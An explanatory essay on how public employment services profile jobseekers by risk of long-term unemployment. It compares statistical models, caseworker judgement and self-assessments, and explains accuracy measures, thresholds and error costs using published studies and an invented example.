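# Combining statistical predictions, caseworker override and jobseekers' self-assessments in public employment services

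## How employment services sort jobseekers by risk

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, advises them and assigns some of them to active labour market programmes, such as job search assistance, training or subsidised jobs. Many people who register will find work quickly with little help. Others will still be looking after twelve months, the usual threshold for long-term unemployment. Profiling means sorting jobseekers by their expected chance of finding work, usually soon after they register, so that the agency can decide whom to see first and what to offer. The forecast can come from a statistical model, a caseworker's judgement or the jobseeker's own answers, and most agencies use some mixture of these.

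Employment services forecast who is likely to become long-term unemployed so that they can help those people early. If an agency waited twelve months, it would know exactly who they were, but its help would reach them a year late. No agency has the staff to give everyone intensive support from the first day. Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 European employment services in the spring of 2025 for *Trends in PES*. Limited human resources were a current problem for 24 of them and larger caseloads for 23, and 20 had fewer staff than two years before. According to the OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026), governments also increasingly expect these agencies to serve workers at risk of losing their jobs and people outside the labour force, under tight budgets. In Greece, according to World Bank slides, jobseekers waited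 a long time for very short meetings, and the proposed remedy was a model to estimate how much support each of them would need.

How employment services use risk categories varies by country. In the Netherlands, high-risk jobseekers get an early face-to-face interview, while the others get online services and see a counsellor only if they are still unemployed after six months. *Profiling the Unemployed* (Loxha and Morgandi, 2014) reports that caseworkers in Ireland at that time interviewed high-risk jobseekers more intensively and were more likely to place them in public works. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, caseworkers and managers use risk scores only to help decide whom to contact first, according to *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024). Australia introduced online self-service in 2022 for the people closest to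 a job, which freed resources for those further away.

### Three kinds of profiling

The standard classification divides methods of sorting jobseekers by risk into three kinds. The OECD review *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) gives examples of each from across the organisation's member countries, which are mostly rich.

Rule-based profiling sorts people by fixed criteria such as age, education or time since registration. Until October 2018, the Flemish service aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. The rule was easy to explain and run. But if the aim was to reach people at high risk, it put the wrong people first, because a young Fleming was more likely to find a job than a 55-year-old with the same schooling, yet also more likely to get a caseworker's support. The reason was partly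 political, since the EU had promised its young people an early offer of work or training. Loxha and Morgandi point out that broad rules also tend either to give help to people who would have found work anyway or to delay it for those who would not.

In caseworker-based profiling, caseworkers decide how to sort jobseekers. In Germany, at the time of the 2019 review, they classed people as easy or hard to integrate after a one-hour interview at the start of their unemployment. Interviews can reveal information that no database holds, but they are slow, and the result depends on how much time and skill the caseworker has.

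Statistical profiling fits a model to the records of earlier jobseekers and uses it to predict outcomes for new ones. The United States had a system fully operating in 1996 and Australia in 1998. Most models predict the probability of long-term unemployment, for which the threshold may be six or twelve months. A few predict other outcomes, such as New Zealand's model, which estimated the lifetime cost of income support. Using a model costs less than an hour of interviewing, and a model can weigh many characteristics at once, whereas a rule uses two or three.

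Few systems rely on only one method. The Dutch system combines a statistical model with a rule that everyone gets an invitation after six months, whatever their score. According to the 2019 review, Austria's tool divided jobseekers into three service streams. A rule then moved low-scoring people under 25 up to the middle stream, and caseworkers could reassign anyone else. Desiere and colleagues list the Flemish model as compulsory for caseworkers, but explain that the agency meant it to assist their decisions, not impose them, so "compulsory" may mean that caseworkers have to look at a score without having to follow it.

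It is hard to say how many countries now use such tools. Jalvingh and colleagues report that profiling is at least partly digital in 22 of the 32 European services (three of them Belgian, so this is not a count of countries). Eighteen mix digital and in-person steps, three work mostly digitally and one, Estonia's, works entirely digitally. Digital profiling is not necessarily statistical, since an online form with fixed rules also counts as digital. Croatia, meanwhile, is in the mostly in-person group although its counsellors use statistically assisted profiling. The 2019 review listed eleven OECD countries that used statistical models. The number has probably risen since, because the OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of advice to Bulgaria's employment agency, names Estonia and Portugal among the users, and neither was on the 2019 list.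 The chapter gives no total.

### From registration to decision

Anna, an invented jobseeker aged 52, has lost her job as a warehouse clerk. Each step in her story exists in some country, but no country works exactly as the story describes.

Anna first supplies information about herself when she registers online. She states her education and past occupations, and perhaps mentions a bad back or a parent who needs care. The agency supplements these self-reported facts with its own records, such as those of earlier spells of work and unemployment. Some services then ask jobseekers to complete a questionnaire. The Dutch one has twenty statements, on subjects ranging from how jobseekers see their return to work to how they intend to search. It is voluntary, and about 70 per cent of people respond. Ireland made its questionnaire part of the benefit claim. Australia let people skip some sensitive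 questions but advised them to disclose as much as they could.

A jobseeker's self-assessment can include facts, such as "I have a forklift licence", and forecasts, such as "I will probably have a job by summer". A statistical model can use both, but either can be wrong or strategic. Loxha and Morgandi warn that people who mainly want to maximise their benefits may withhold key information.

The model turns this information into a score, such as an estimated probability of 0.46 that Anna will still be unemployed in twelve months. This estimate can later be checked against what happens. Someone in the agency chooses the threshold, which is the score at which the prediction switches from one category to the other. If the threshold is 0.35, Anna is classed as high-risk, and the caseworker's screen shows a recommendation to invite her early.

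In Norway, a counsellor assesses the computer's suggested category at this point, and it takes effect only once the counsellor confirms it. Elsewhere, the caseworker's first real chance to step in is the meeting, which is also the second point at which Anna can give information about herself. Suppose she mentions that her old employer expects to rehire in March. Whether the model can use that depends on its design. Bulgaria's current tool uses only entries from fixed lists, such as age and education level, and ignores free text, including interview notes, so Anna's news can change her category only if the counsellor changes it by hand. Flanders feeds information that caseworkers have collected back into its model. In a Swiss pilot in the canton of Fribourg, caseworkers asked about motivation, health, wage expectations and job search in the first interview, and the model used the answers for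 its forecast.

The caseworker then accepts or overrides the recommendation. A Dutch counsellor may adjust the profile during the conversation, and a Bulgarian one can confirm the recommended group, change it, or choose a third group that the tool does not use. This decision shapes Anna's action plan, the agreed list of steps and services.

If Anna had scored 0.30, she would have had no scheduled interview before month six under the Dutch arrangement. The right to override the score therefore helps people much less if the model has wrongly put them in the low-risk group, because the recommendation postpones the meeting at which a caseworker might correct the error. The Flemish strategy of 2018, by contrast, aimed to screen every new jobseeker within six weeks and used the score only to decide the order.

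### Measuring the forecast

The usual measures of how good such a forecast is all come from one small table. In the invented example here, 100 jobseekers register and 20 of them are still unemployed after twelve months. The positive outcome, meaning the one the model is meant to predict, is long-term unemployment.

| | Still unemployed after 12 months | Found work within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
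| Model predicts long-term unemployment | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Model predicts a return to work | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the prediction puts in the right category, here 12 plus 64 out of 100, or 76 per cent. Simply predicting that everybody will find work would be more accurate, because it would be right about 80 people out of 100. But it would identify none of the 20 people the agency is looking for, while the model identifies 12. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless one also knows how accurate it would be to always predict the more common outcome.

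The true positive rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the model flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom it flagged, here 16 of 80, or 20 per cent. A caseworker who sees the 28 flagged people will meet more who did not need the flag (16) than who did (12), because the group that finds work is four times as large.

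Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers without changing the model. If a stricter threshold flags only 10 people, 6 of them correctly, accuracy rises to 82 per cent, but the model misses 14 of the 20. If a looser one flags 48 people, 16 of them correctly, accuracy falls to 64 per cent, but the model misses only 4. An agency that chose its threshold for accuracy alone would therefore choose the stricter one and miss most of the people it built the tool for.

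ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold because it measures only how well a model ranks people. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who stayed unemployed and one who found work, in which the person who stayed unemployed has the higher score. Ties count as half. In the example above, 20 people stayed unemployed and 80 found work, which gives 1,600 pairs. If the model sorts people only into the four levels separated by the three thresholds, the count is 1,208, for a ROC-AUC of 0.755. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The Flemish model has a ROC-AUC of about 0.76, so it ranks people roughly as well as this invented one.

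Published accuracy figures are hard to compare directly because the models predict different outcomes. Desiere and colleagues report an accuracy of 67 per cent for Flanders, 70 per cent for the Netherlands and 80 to 85 per cent for Austria. The Flemish model predicts unemployment beyond six months, the Dutch one beyond twelve, and the Austrian one whether a person will reach a set number of months in unsubsidised work. The figures also depend on how common each outcome is. For Flanders, 67 per cent is a real gain over predicting the same outcome for everyone if half of jobseekers pass the six-month mark, but no gain if a third do. Desiere and colleagues do not give those shares in their comparison.

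### What each error costs

A false positive is help given to someone who did not need it. The agency pays for interviews or a course, and the person finds work about when she would have anyway, which economists call deadweight. The help also takes up her time and, where places are scarce, takes a place from someone else. A false negative is help withheld from someone who needed it, or given six months late. The jobseeker bears most of the harm, through lost income and a longer spell out of work, and the public pays for benefits and more expensive support later. Desiere and colleagues add that each visible mistake of either kind erodes trust in the tool.

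Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, though hardly anyone believes they are equally bad. If a miss is five times as bad as a needless intervention, the weighted errors total 74 for the strict threshold (14 misses at five each, plus 4 false alarms), 56 for the middle one and 52 for the loose one, reversing their ranking by accuracy. In general, if a false alarm has weight F and a miss has weight M, flagging a person with risk p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p exceeds F / (F + M). With M at five times F, the threshold is one in six. This assumes that the scores are true probabilities, that help prevents the harm of a miss equally well for everyone, and that the agency can help everyone above the threshold.

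Often the agency does not have enough places, and then capacity sets the threshold. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) treats the employment office as having a fixed number of places and a ranking that is only partly right. The agency can improve the ranking, which mostly requires richer information on each jobseeker, or pay for more places. In the invented example, going from 28 places to 48 reaches 4 more of the people at risk, or one for every 5 places added. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to study the same trade-off, and examines how far an agency must expand its screening to make up for its model's errors.

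In a 2014 comparison, Sweden's public employment service checked its model's predictions and its caseworkers' judgements against what later happened to the jobseekers. The model identified more of the people who became long-term unemployed but also produced a particularly large number of false alarms, and its total errors were about the same as the caseworkers'. Which did better therefore depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. Desiere and colleagues note that this evidence is weak, because the service ran the comparison after rolling the tool out nationally, and caseworkers may have seen the model's prediction before giving their own. A more fundamental problem is that some people flagged by the model or a caseworker got early help and then found work before becoming long-term unemployed. They count as false alarms, although some may have found work because of the help.

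## What a statistical model can predict

If the model behind Anna's score of 0.46 is sound, about 46 in 100 jobseekers with scores like hers will still be unemployed after a year, but the model can't predict which ones.

Germany's employment agency makes very little use of statistical profiling, but its records are good enough for researchers to try it out. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) did so and documented each step in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*.

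The study used 643,690 spells of unemployment that started between 2010 and 2016, drawn from a 2 per cent sample of the country's labour records. It counted each person's spells separately because an agency would profile the same person again at every new registration. Of these spells, 15.2 per cent lasted more than a year. Each spell had 157 inputs, all already on file when the person registered, such as age, education, last wage, days in earlier jobs and days on benefits. The inputs left out gender and nationality, and adding them back hardly changed the results.

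They then fitted their models to 20,000 spells from each year from 2010 to 2015, and tested them on all 89,710 spells that began in 2016. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, so testing it on the same spells would overstate how well it predicts new ones. Testing on later entrants also reflects how an agency would use the model, which is to predict outcomes for new jobseekers from the records of earlier ones. When the outcome takes twelve months to observe, the most recent usable records describe people who registered a year ago.

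Bach and colleagues tried two thresholds for the models' scores of the new spells, flagging either the top 10 per cent or the top 25 per cent.

### Logistic regression and random forests

Most agencies that use a model use logistic regression. It gives each input a weight, adds the weights up and converts the sum into a probability. In an invented model, the starting value is −1.5, the weight for being over 50 is 0.9 and the weight for an earlier long spell of unemployment is 0.44. Anna has both characteristics, so her sum is −0.16. The conversion is 1 / (1 + e^−sum), which gives 0.46. Someone with neither characteristic would get 0.18. The weights are easy to read, and a caseworker could explain them. But an earlier long spell adds 0.44 to the sum whatever the person's age or trade, unless the analyst adds a separate weight for the combination.

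A random forest finds combinations of characteristics that predict who will stay unemployed, without anyone having to specify them. It is built from decision trees, which split people into groups through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50 and then whether they were employed for most of last year. At each step, the procedure picks the question that best separates those who stayed unemployed from those who didn't. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the data, so the forest grows hundreds, each on a random part of the data with a random choice of inputs, and averages their forecasts. Gradient boosting, a related method, grows small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. People can't read either model as they would a list of weights.

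In the German test, the more flexible methods predicted only slightly better than logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which helps it cope with many overlapping inputs. The penalised regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.760, the random forest 0.763 and gradient boosting 0.770. Plain logistic regression reached 0.700, so adding the penalty improved the score six times as much as then switching to gradient boosting.

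### What goes into the model

The inputs seem to matter more. *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023) uses Swedish registers covering more than seven million unemployment spells. The data include incomes, employers and benefits, as well as bank balances for some people and IQ scores for military recruits. (These figures come from the manuscript; the *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2025.) The main model predicts whether people who registered in 2006 left unemployment within six months.

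The study measured success by R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. With only age, sex, education, family and citizenship, R-squared was 0.057. Adding the jobseeker's own earnings raised it to 0.086, other income to 0.094, and employment history to 0.128. With everything in the main model, it was 0.136. Most of the gain from employment history came from the most recent year alone. Further additions helped less. Occupation raised R-squared by about 5 per cent of its value, and details of benefits raised it by slightly less. An ordinary linear model did slightly better than the study's combination of three machine-learning methods.

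German data show the same pattern for unemployment lasting more than six months. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, trained random forests on people who registered in 2016 and tested them on those who registered in 2018. Personal characteristics alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.63, as did recent work history alone. Together they gave 0.67, and using up to seven years of work history raised that to 0.69. Adding regional labour market data did not improve the result. Logistic regression got no higher than 0.63, but this is limited evidence in favour of forests because they tested only plain logistic regression, which also did badly in the study by Bach and colleagues.

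Catalonia's employment service scores jobseekers from 0 to 139 points, based on their skills and work experience and on unemployment in their occupation and sector. Officials set the points by judgement. In *From rules to forests*, Junquera and Kern (2024) fitted models to unemployment spells that began between 2017 and 2020 and compared them with the points system on 11,082 spells from 2022. They excluded anyone who had joined a programme during the spell, because successful help would have made a correct warning look wrong.

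The points system had a ROC-AUC of 0.593, not far above guessing, while the random forest reached 0.735. One reason may be that the points system uses neither the time since the last spell of unemployment nor the number of earlier spells, which were the strongest predictors in all the models. The choice of method also mattered here, because plain logistic regression reached only 0.646. On the full set of spells from 2022, the forest's lead over logistic regression shrank to less than 0.02, so forests may predict better mainly for groups that differ from the training data.

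Junquera and Kern also checked calibration, meaning whether about 30 in 100 people with a score of 0.3 stay unemployed. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Calibration matters if a caseworker tells Anna her score, or if an agency derives its threshold from the costs of the two errors, which works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. The forest's scores were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the points system's by 22.3. The comparison is a little unfair to the points system, because the service never presented its points as probabilities.

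### The same model, different people

The German gradient boosting model is an example of how the threshold alone can affect results. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for spells that began in 2016.

| Spells flagged | Number flagged | Of these, lasted over a year | Share of all long spells found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 87.2% |
| Top 10 per cent of scores | 8,972 | about 3,340 | 29.0% | 84.6% |
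| Top 25 per cent of scores | 22,428 | about 6,640 | 57.7% | 77.0% |

Going from the stricter to the looser threshold adds about 13,500 flags, of which roughly one in four is correct. Whether the looser threshold is worthwhile depends on what the agency does with the people it flags. That accuracy might justify an interview but perhaps not an expensive course. According to *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021), the US state of Kentucky based its cutoff on its budget. It ranked claimants in twenty bands by risk and called them to mandatory training from the top band down until the money ran out.

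The threshold also changes the mix of people the agency sees. Under the plain logistic regression, the top 10 per cent had an average age of 48, and 9 per cent of them were not German. In the top 25 per cent, the average age was 40, and 21 per cent were not German. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) found in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that different thresholds have very different implications for fairness.

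Swapping one good model for another also changes the list. The penalised regression and gradient boosting differ by only 0.01 in ROC-AUC, but of the 8,972 spells that each puts in its top 10 per cent, only about 6,440 are on both lists. The other 2,530 or so on each list are there because an analyst chose one model over another that almost any agency would consider equally good. Profiling therefore moves some arbitrary discretion to the people who build the model, whom jobseekers never meet, although its supporters often say it removes such discretion.

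A service could truthfully report different detection rates for the same model, depending on the threshold it used to flag jobseekers. In Catalonia, Junquera and Kern's random forest found 86 per cent of long unemployment spells with a threshold that gave equal weight to the true positive rate and to avoiding false alarms. It found 40 per cent with a threshold meant to flag only about the top tenth of scores.

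### What agencies publish about accuracy

Most services publish little about how well their models predict. Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, reviewed the tools of thirteen OECD countries, which reported accuracies between 60 and 86 per cent. None of the countries explained its method, broke down the errors, or gave the sample or period used to check the forecasts. Gallagher and Griffin suspect that many of the figures are actually true positive rates for long-term unemployment, which ignore false alarms. They infer this from a handful of national studies, and the agencies haven't released enough information to rule it out. They also found no service that makes its threshold public.

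In 2013, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reported a trial that applied Australia's profiling tool to 1,085 unemployed people. Twelve months later, 91 of them were still out of work. Flagging the people with the top 30 per cent of scores identified 64 of the 91 but also produced 262 false alarms. The same result can be reported as 70 per cent (the share of the long-term unemployed who were flagged), 73 per cent (the share of all participants classified correctly) or 20 per cent (the share of flagged people who became long-term unemployed).

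With only the top 8 per cent flagged, the tool correctly flagged 29 people and wrongly flagged 58. One in three flagged people became long-term unemployed, against one in twelve of the whole group. An agency with 87 places would therefore have reached about four times as many people who became long-term unemployed as it would have by choosing at random, though it would still have missed 62. Given that improvement, I think Gallagher and Griffin go too far in calling the tool operationally useless at that setting.

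### Why accuracy levels off

None of these scores is new, since they describe people who registered in Sweden in 2006, in Germany in 2016 and 2018, and in Catalonia in 2022. They are still close together, even though the models differ considerably in design. Junquera and Kern put most published ROC-AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8. If better methods and data from extra registers improve the forecasts so little, something else must be limiting their accuracy.

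Part of what a model fails to predict is chance. Suppose jobseekers' true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a model predicted each one exactly. Its R-squared would still be only one third, as Mueller and Spinnewijn point out, because the outcome is a yes or a no and the prediction is a probability. By the same reasoning, its ROC-AUC would be about 0.83 and its accuracy at most 75 per cent. Of two people with a risk of 0.5, one may get a job because a vacancy opens in week three, and no record from before registration could have distinguished them. Real risks probably bunch more closely, which would lower these limits further. A ROC-AUC of 0.77 may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks.

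Poor records of the outcome also limit what a model can predict. In the German data, a spell can end because the person found work or because she stopped reporting to the agency. The Swedish model also counts leaving the register for other reasons as success. When Mueller and Spinnewijn stopped counting exits into education or for unknown reasons as finding a job, R-squared fell from 0.136 to 0.117. So a model can rank people well by how soon they will leave the register, but somewhat less well by how soon they will work. The result hardly changed when Mueller and Spinnewijn removed spells with a programme in the first six months, so early help doesn't seem to distort the outcome much.

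A statistical model can become less accurate when the labour market changes. Kunaschk and Lang's random forests had a steady ROC-AUC of 0.69 to 0.70 for people who registered between 2013 and 2018. It fell to 0.67 for those who registered in 2019, the last of whom were still searching when the first lockdown began, and to 0.65 for 2020. People who lost their jobs in 2020 had previously had higher wages and steadier work than earlier entrants, so under the old pattern they should have found work sooner. Instead, the share who stayed unemployed for more than six months rose from 29 to 40 per cent.

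The best accuracy that any threshold could achieve fell much more sharply, from 72.3 per cent in 2018 to 62.8 per cent in 2020, mostly because staying unemployed became more common. Predicting that nobody would stay unemployed would have been right about 71 per cent of the time in 2018 but only about 60 per cent in 2020. Compared with that baseline, the model was slightly more useful during the pandemic than before it.

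Such a shift mainly distorts the level of the scores. All four Catalan models, trained on data that included 2020, overestimated the risk in 2022. Their average forecasts were between about 28 and 33 per cent, but 16.6 per cent of spells became long. The pandemic year is probably only part of the reason, since the forecasts also exceeded the share of training spells that had become long, about a quarter. The ranking was much less affected, with ROC-AUCs of 0.74 to 0.76. Mueller and Spinnewijn also found that models fitted in other years, even distant ones, still predicted outcomes in 2006 well. An agency can probably keep using an ageing model for a while if it only needs to know whom to call first, but it has to refit the model if it flags everyone above 0.35 or tells people their odds.

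### What a register cannot hold

The remaining limit is missing information. In the Swedish study, Mueller and Spinnewijn estimated its size by looking at people with more than one spell of unemployment. If someone keeps finding work faster or more slowly than the model predicts, the registers must be missing something lasting about that person. These unrecorded differences were about half as large as the differences the model could predict.

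Work histories surely reflect some of a person's motivation and personality, since people who search hard tend to have shorter gaps, as Bach and colleagues argue for the German data. But the Swedish model also had detailed histories, and the unexplained differences remained. Histories also can't reflect very recent changes. If Anna's mother fell ill last month, or her old employer plans to rehire in March, thirty years of records won't show it.

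Much of the missing information is similarly ordinary, such as a bad back that Anna has never reported to any office, the lowest wage she would accept, how many applications she sends, and whether a former colleague is asking around for her. An agency could try to record some of it, but van Landeghem and colleagues note that measures of soft skills, which smaller academic studies often use, are hard to collect for everyone who registers. Anna could tell the agency most of it if asked, but a caseworker is better placed to judge other things, such as how she comes across in conversation. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) collected forecasts from German jobseekers and their caseworkers, and found that both sometimes contained information that a model trained on the registers had missed.

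## What jobseekers' own answers add

Anna could tell the employment service things that its records may lack. She could report facts, such as her bad back, her mother's need for care or her not having a car. She could also describe her attitudes and behaviour, such as how she feels about going back to work and how many employers she contacted last month. Finally, she could estimate her own chance of having a job within three months or a year. Several national tools use facts and attitudes, but the best evidence on jobseekers' own estimates comes from research surveys.

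### Facts the register lacks

The less an agency already knows about jobseekers, the more it has to ask them. According to the OECD's *Digital tools at the State Employment Agency*, Latvia's employment agency had jobseekers' ages and disabilities on file but little else that its profiling needed. Counsellors therefore used the first interview to ask about care duties, health, addiction, criminal history and motivation, and then counted risk factors. Being over 50 counted as one factor and caring for a young child as two, and a total between three and six put a person in the middle of three groups. The weights were arbitrary, and the agency kept only the final result in its main system, so it was hard to find out later which answers had predicted anything.

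Australia based most of the weights in its Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which produces a risk score, on data from a study of people who were on the unemployment register in late 1995 and early 1996. According to Duell and de Moraes's *Review of statistical profiling*, officials sent these people a questionnaire 12 to 15 months later to find out who had found work. It also covered things the register recorded badly or not at all, such as disability, family situation and command of English. A regression then estimated how much each characteristic added to the risk of long-term unemployment when the others stayed the same. The survey could not test some factors, including homelessness and a criminal record, so a working group of experts used its own judgement to recommend adding them.

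*Job Seeker Classification Instrument*, part of a discussion paper by the Australian Law Reform Commission, lists examples of the points a jobseeker got in 2011: two for poor English, three for living in temporary accommodation, four for being unemployed and up to twelve for time on income support. The most points in these examples were for time on income support, which the government could look up in its own payment records. This may work badly for a refugee who has just arrived, because she has no payment history and gets none of those points. In 2010, *The JSCI and CALD jobseekers*, a submission by AMES, a provider that works with migrants, proposed treating a refugee visa as equivalent to 12 to 23 months on income support, worth six points.

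By 2022, Australian jobseekers could answer the Job Seeker Snapshot questions online in about ten minutes, by phone or with an employment provider's help. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Job Seeker Snapshot Overview* (2022) lists questions on recent work, qualifications, internet skills, health, English, housing, family, transport and criminal convictions. Being a recent refugee is now one of the factors. The department periodically re-estimates the factors' weights with a logistic regression on newer data.

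Jobseekers who report problems such as domestic violence, gambling addiction, grief, severe stress or poor sleep can also be sent to a specialist for further assessment. The specialist rates the problem's effect on the person's ability to work or look for work as none, low, medium or high. If the specialist finds a lasting medical condition or a limit on working hours, the system automatically adds it to the person's record. If Anna mentions her back problem on the form, she might end up with an official work capacity of 15 to 22 hours a week.

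The cleanest way to measure what such questions add would be to fit models with and without them to data on the same people. A rougher comparison is possible between two Irish models. The first, developed in 2009, relied on a questionnaire because the registers lacked data on education, health, literacy and months spent in and out of work. In 2014, researchers built another from register data alone, for people who had been unemployed for over a year and had never filled in the questionnaire. Duell and de Moraes report that the first model classified about 69 per cent of people correctly and the second 66 per cent, both at a threshold of 0.5. This three-point difference is only a rough indication of what the questionnaire added, because the models covered different people at different times and the registers had improved in the meantime.

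### Attitudes and search behaviour

The Dutch Work Profiler relies more heavily than the Irish questionnaire on how people feel about work and how they look for it. Its developers started with 500 questionnaire items from the research literature. They compared the answers of long-term unemployed people with those of people who had found work quickly, and kept the 155 items on which the two groups differed most clearly. But this comparison couldn't show which answers predict unemployment, because someone who has been out of work for a year may have lost confidence as a result. They therefore sent the 155 items to about 33,000 people in North Holland who had just become unemployed in 2008 or 2009, and checked a year later who was back at work.

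The version for caseworkers included eleven factors, covered by about twenty questions. Age was the strongest predictor. The others were years in the last job, trouble understanding Dutch, views on returning to work, feeling too ill to work, contact with employers, intention to look for work, a tendency to blame outside circumstances, and three ratings of the person's ability to work (general, physical and mental). The developers left out a measure of perceived health because it took 13 questions, and added the rating of physical ability because caseworkers asked for it.

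With a threshold of 0.5, the eleven factors classified 69 per cent of people correctly. That is better than predicting a return to work for everyone, which would have been right for the 58 per cent who found work within a year. But the developers could analyse only 3,618 people, about 11 per cent of those they had written to, and people willing to answer 155 questions about their job search probably differ from those who are not. A 2018 study proposed a model with 18 factors, six of them from the agency's own records, that was right about 70 per cent of the time.

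Attitudes seem to add less when an agency already has good records. Denmark's tool, as Desiere and colleagues described it in 2019, used a decision tree to predict from register data and an online questionnaire whether a person would be unemployed for more than 26 weeks. Adding the questionnaire did not make the predictions much more accurate. In a German study from 2014, Arni, Caliendo and colleagues added people's expectations, family background, search behaviour, personality and life satisfaction to detailed work histories. The model fitted significantly better, but its accuracy was still only about 65 per cent. Attitudes probably add less in these cases because work histories already reflect some of a person's motivation and personality.

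Even so, the answers may help a caseworker decide what to do. The Dutch tool compares a jobseeker's score on each factor with the average among people who returned to work, in five bands from far below to far above. If Anna scores far below average on contact with employers, her caseworker can work on that with her, unlike her age. In a 2011 pilot with nine caseworkers and 50 jobseekers, the caseworkers found the results helpful. But a factor that predicts re-employment doesn't necessarily cause it. People who contact few employers may do so because they know that few would hire them, in which case contacting more would achieve little.

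In Flanders, the model uses jobseekers' clicks on the employment agency's website, including clicks on vacancies, as a sign of how actively they are searching. Using click records instead of asking jobseekers avoids some of the problems of questionnaires, but it misses people who look for work elsewhere or through friends.

### A stated chance of finding work

Agencies have mostly used jobseekers' views of their own prospects to guide conversations with them. In Denmark's older system, used from 2004 to 2008, caseworkers first ran a statistical model and then asked about those views in the interview. Australia asks jobseekers how confident they are in looking for work, and DEWR presents the question as a way for people to assess themselves and for providers to choose the right support.

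Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, tested how well a numerical estimate predicts what happens. They used a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York interviews about 1,300 American household heads every month, each for up to a year. Between December 2012 and June 2019, the bank interviewed 948 people while they were unemployed. They gave the percentage chance that they would be in work within three months, and again within twelve. Mueller and colleagues then compared the three-month answers with what happened, using 1,201 interviews that three further monthly interviews had followed. (The figures here come from the draft of July 2020; Mueller and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2021.)

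Jobseekers knew a good deal about their chances. Among those whose answers were in the lowest tenth, 18 per cent found work within three months, compared with 72 per cent in the highest tenth. On average, jobseekers who rated their chance 10 percentage points higher were 5.9 points more likely to find work. Among people of the same age, sex, income, education, race and ethnicity, the difference was 4.6 points.

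The stated chance alone had an R-squared of 0.131, almost as high as the 0.148 for all those characteristics together. Combining the stated chance with the characteristics gave 0.218. Mueller and colleagues calculate that even if everyone had known their chances exactly, the answers would have had an R-squared of only about 0.36.

The comparison left out detailed work histories, which people presumably consider when they estimate their own chances, so it doesn't show how much Anna's estimate would add to a good register model. Berg and colleagues' German survey is a stricter test because it compared jobseekers' forecasts with those of a model that included such histories.

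The American jobseekers also overestimated their chances of finding work, by 8 percentage points on average, or about a fifth of the actual rate. Those in their first three months of unemployment were about right on average. Among those unemployed for longer, the actual rate of finding work was much lower, but their stated chances were lower by only about half as much.

People did not become more pessimistic as their own unemployment continued. In the New York data, the same person's estimate of their chance of finding work within three months rose by 0.2 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. Mueller and colleagues also used a survey of people on unemployment insurance in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010, which asked about the chance of finding work within four weeks, and the same person's estimate rose by 2.2 percentage points a month.

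Average optimism about finding work nonetheless falls with time, because people with better chances find jobs and leave the group. According to Mueller and colleagues' model, most of those who remain had poor chances from the start and overestimated them. This is fairly good news for a service that profiles people at registration, because that is when their answers are least biased and predict best. A 10-point difference in the answer went with a 5.7-point difference in job finding among people unemployed for three months or less, but only a 3.5-point difference among those unemployed for seven months or more.

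### Correcting a biased answer

Biased answers can still rank people well. Suppose three hypothetical jobseekers have true chances of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and each states 30 points plus half of their true chance. They will say 40, 55 and 70 per cent. The first answer is far too optimistic, the second slightly too optimistic and the third somewhat too pessimistic, but the order is correct. ROC-AUC depends only on the order, so it would be the same with the stated chances as with the true ones.

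Mueller and colleagues describe beliefs with an equation like this: stated chance = b₀ + b₁ × true chance + error. In the example, b₀ is 30 points and b₁ is 0.5. They estimated b₁ at about 0.53 by comparing how much stated and actual chances fell between people with shorter and longer unemployment. The error term covers everything else, such as a good mood or a hasty guess. If b₁ is positive, only the error can put people in the wrong order.

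Recalibration means converting the answers into realistic probabilities. In the example, an agency could subtract 30 from each answer and double the result. This fails with real answers, because someone who says 95 per cent would be assigned a 130 per cent chance. A very high answer usually reflects both good prospects and some overestimation, while a very low one reflects poor prospects and some underestimation.

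The agency should therefore look at how many earlier jobseekers with similar answers found work. If Anna's answer is in the top tenth, and 72 per cent of earlier jobseekers in that tenth found work, her recalibrated chance is 72 per cent. With enough past cases, a regression can convert answers smoothly across the whole scale instead of by tenths. The agency then needs to check the conversion on later jobseekers, as with any model.

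The agency can also leave the answers unchanged and adjust the threshold. In the example, an agency that wants to flag everyone with a true chance below 50 per cent should flag everyone who says less than 55. Berg and colleagues corrected the threshold for jobseekers' forecasts in their German survey. If a statistical model uses the stated chance together with the register data, it needs no separate correction, because the weight it gives the answer is estimated from past cases.

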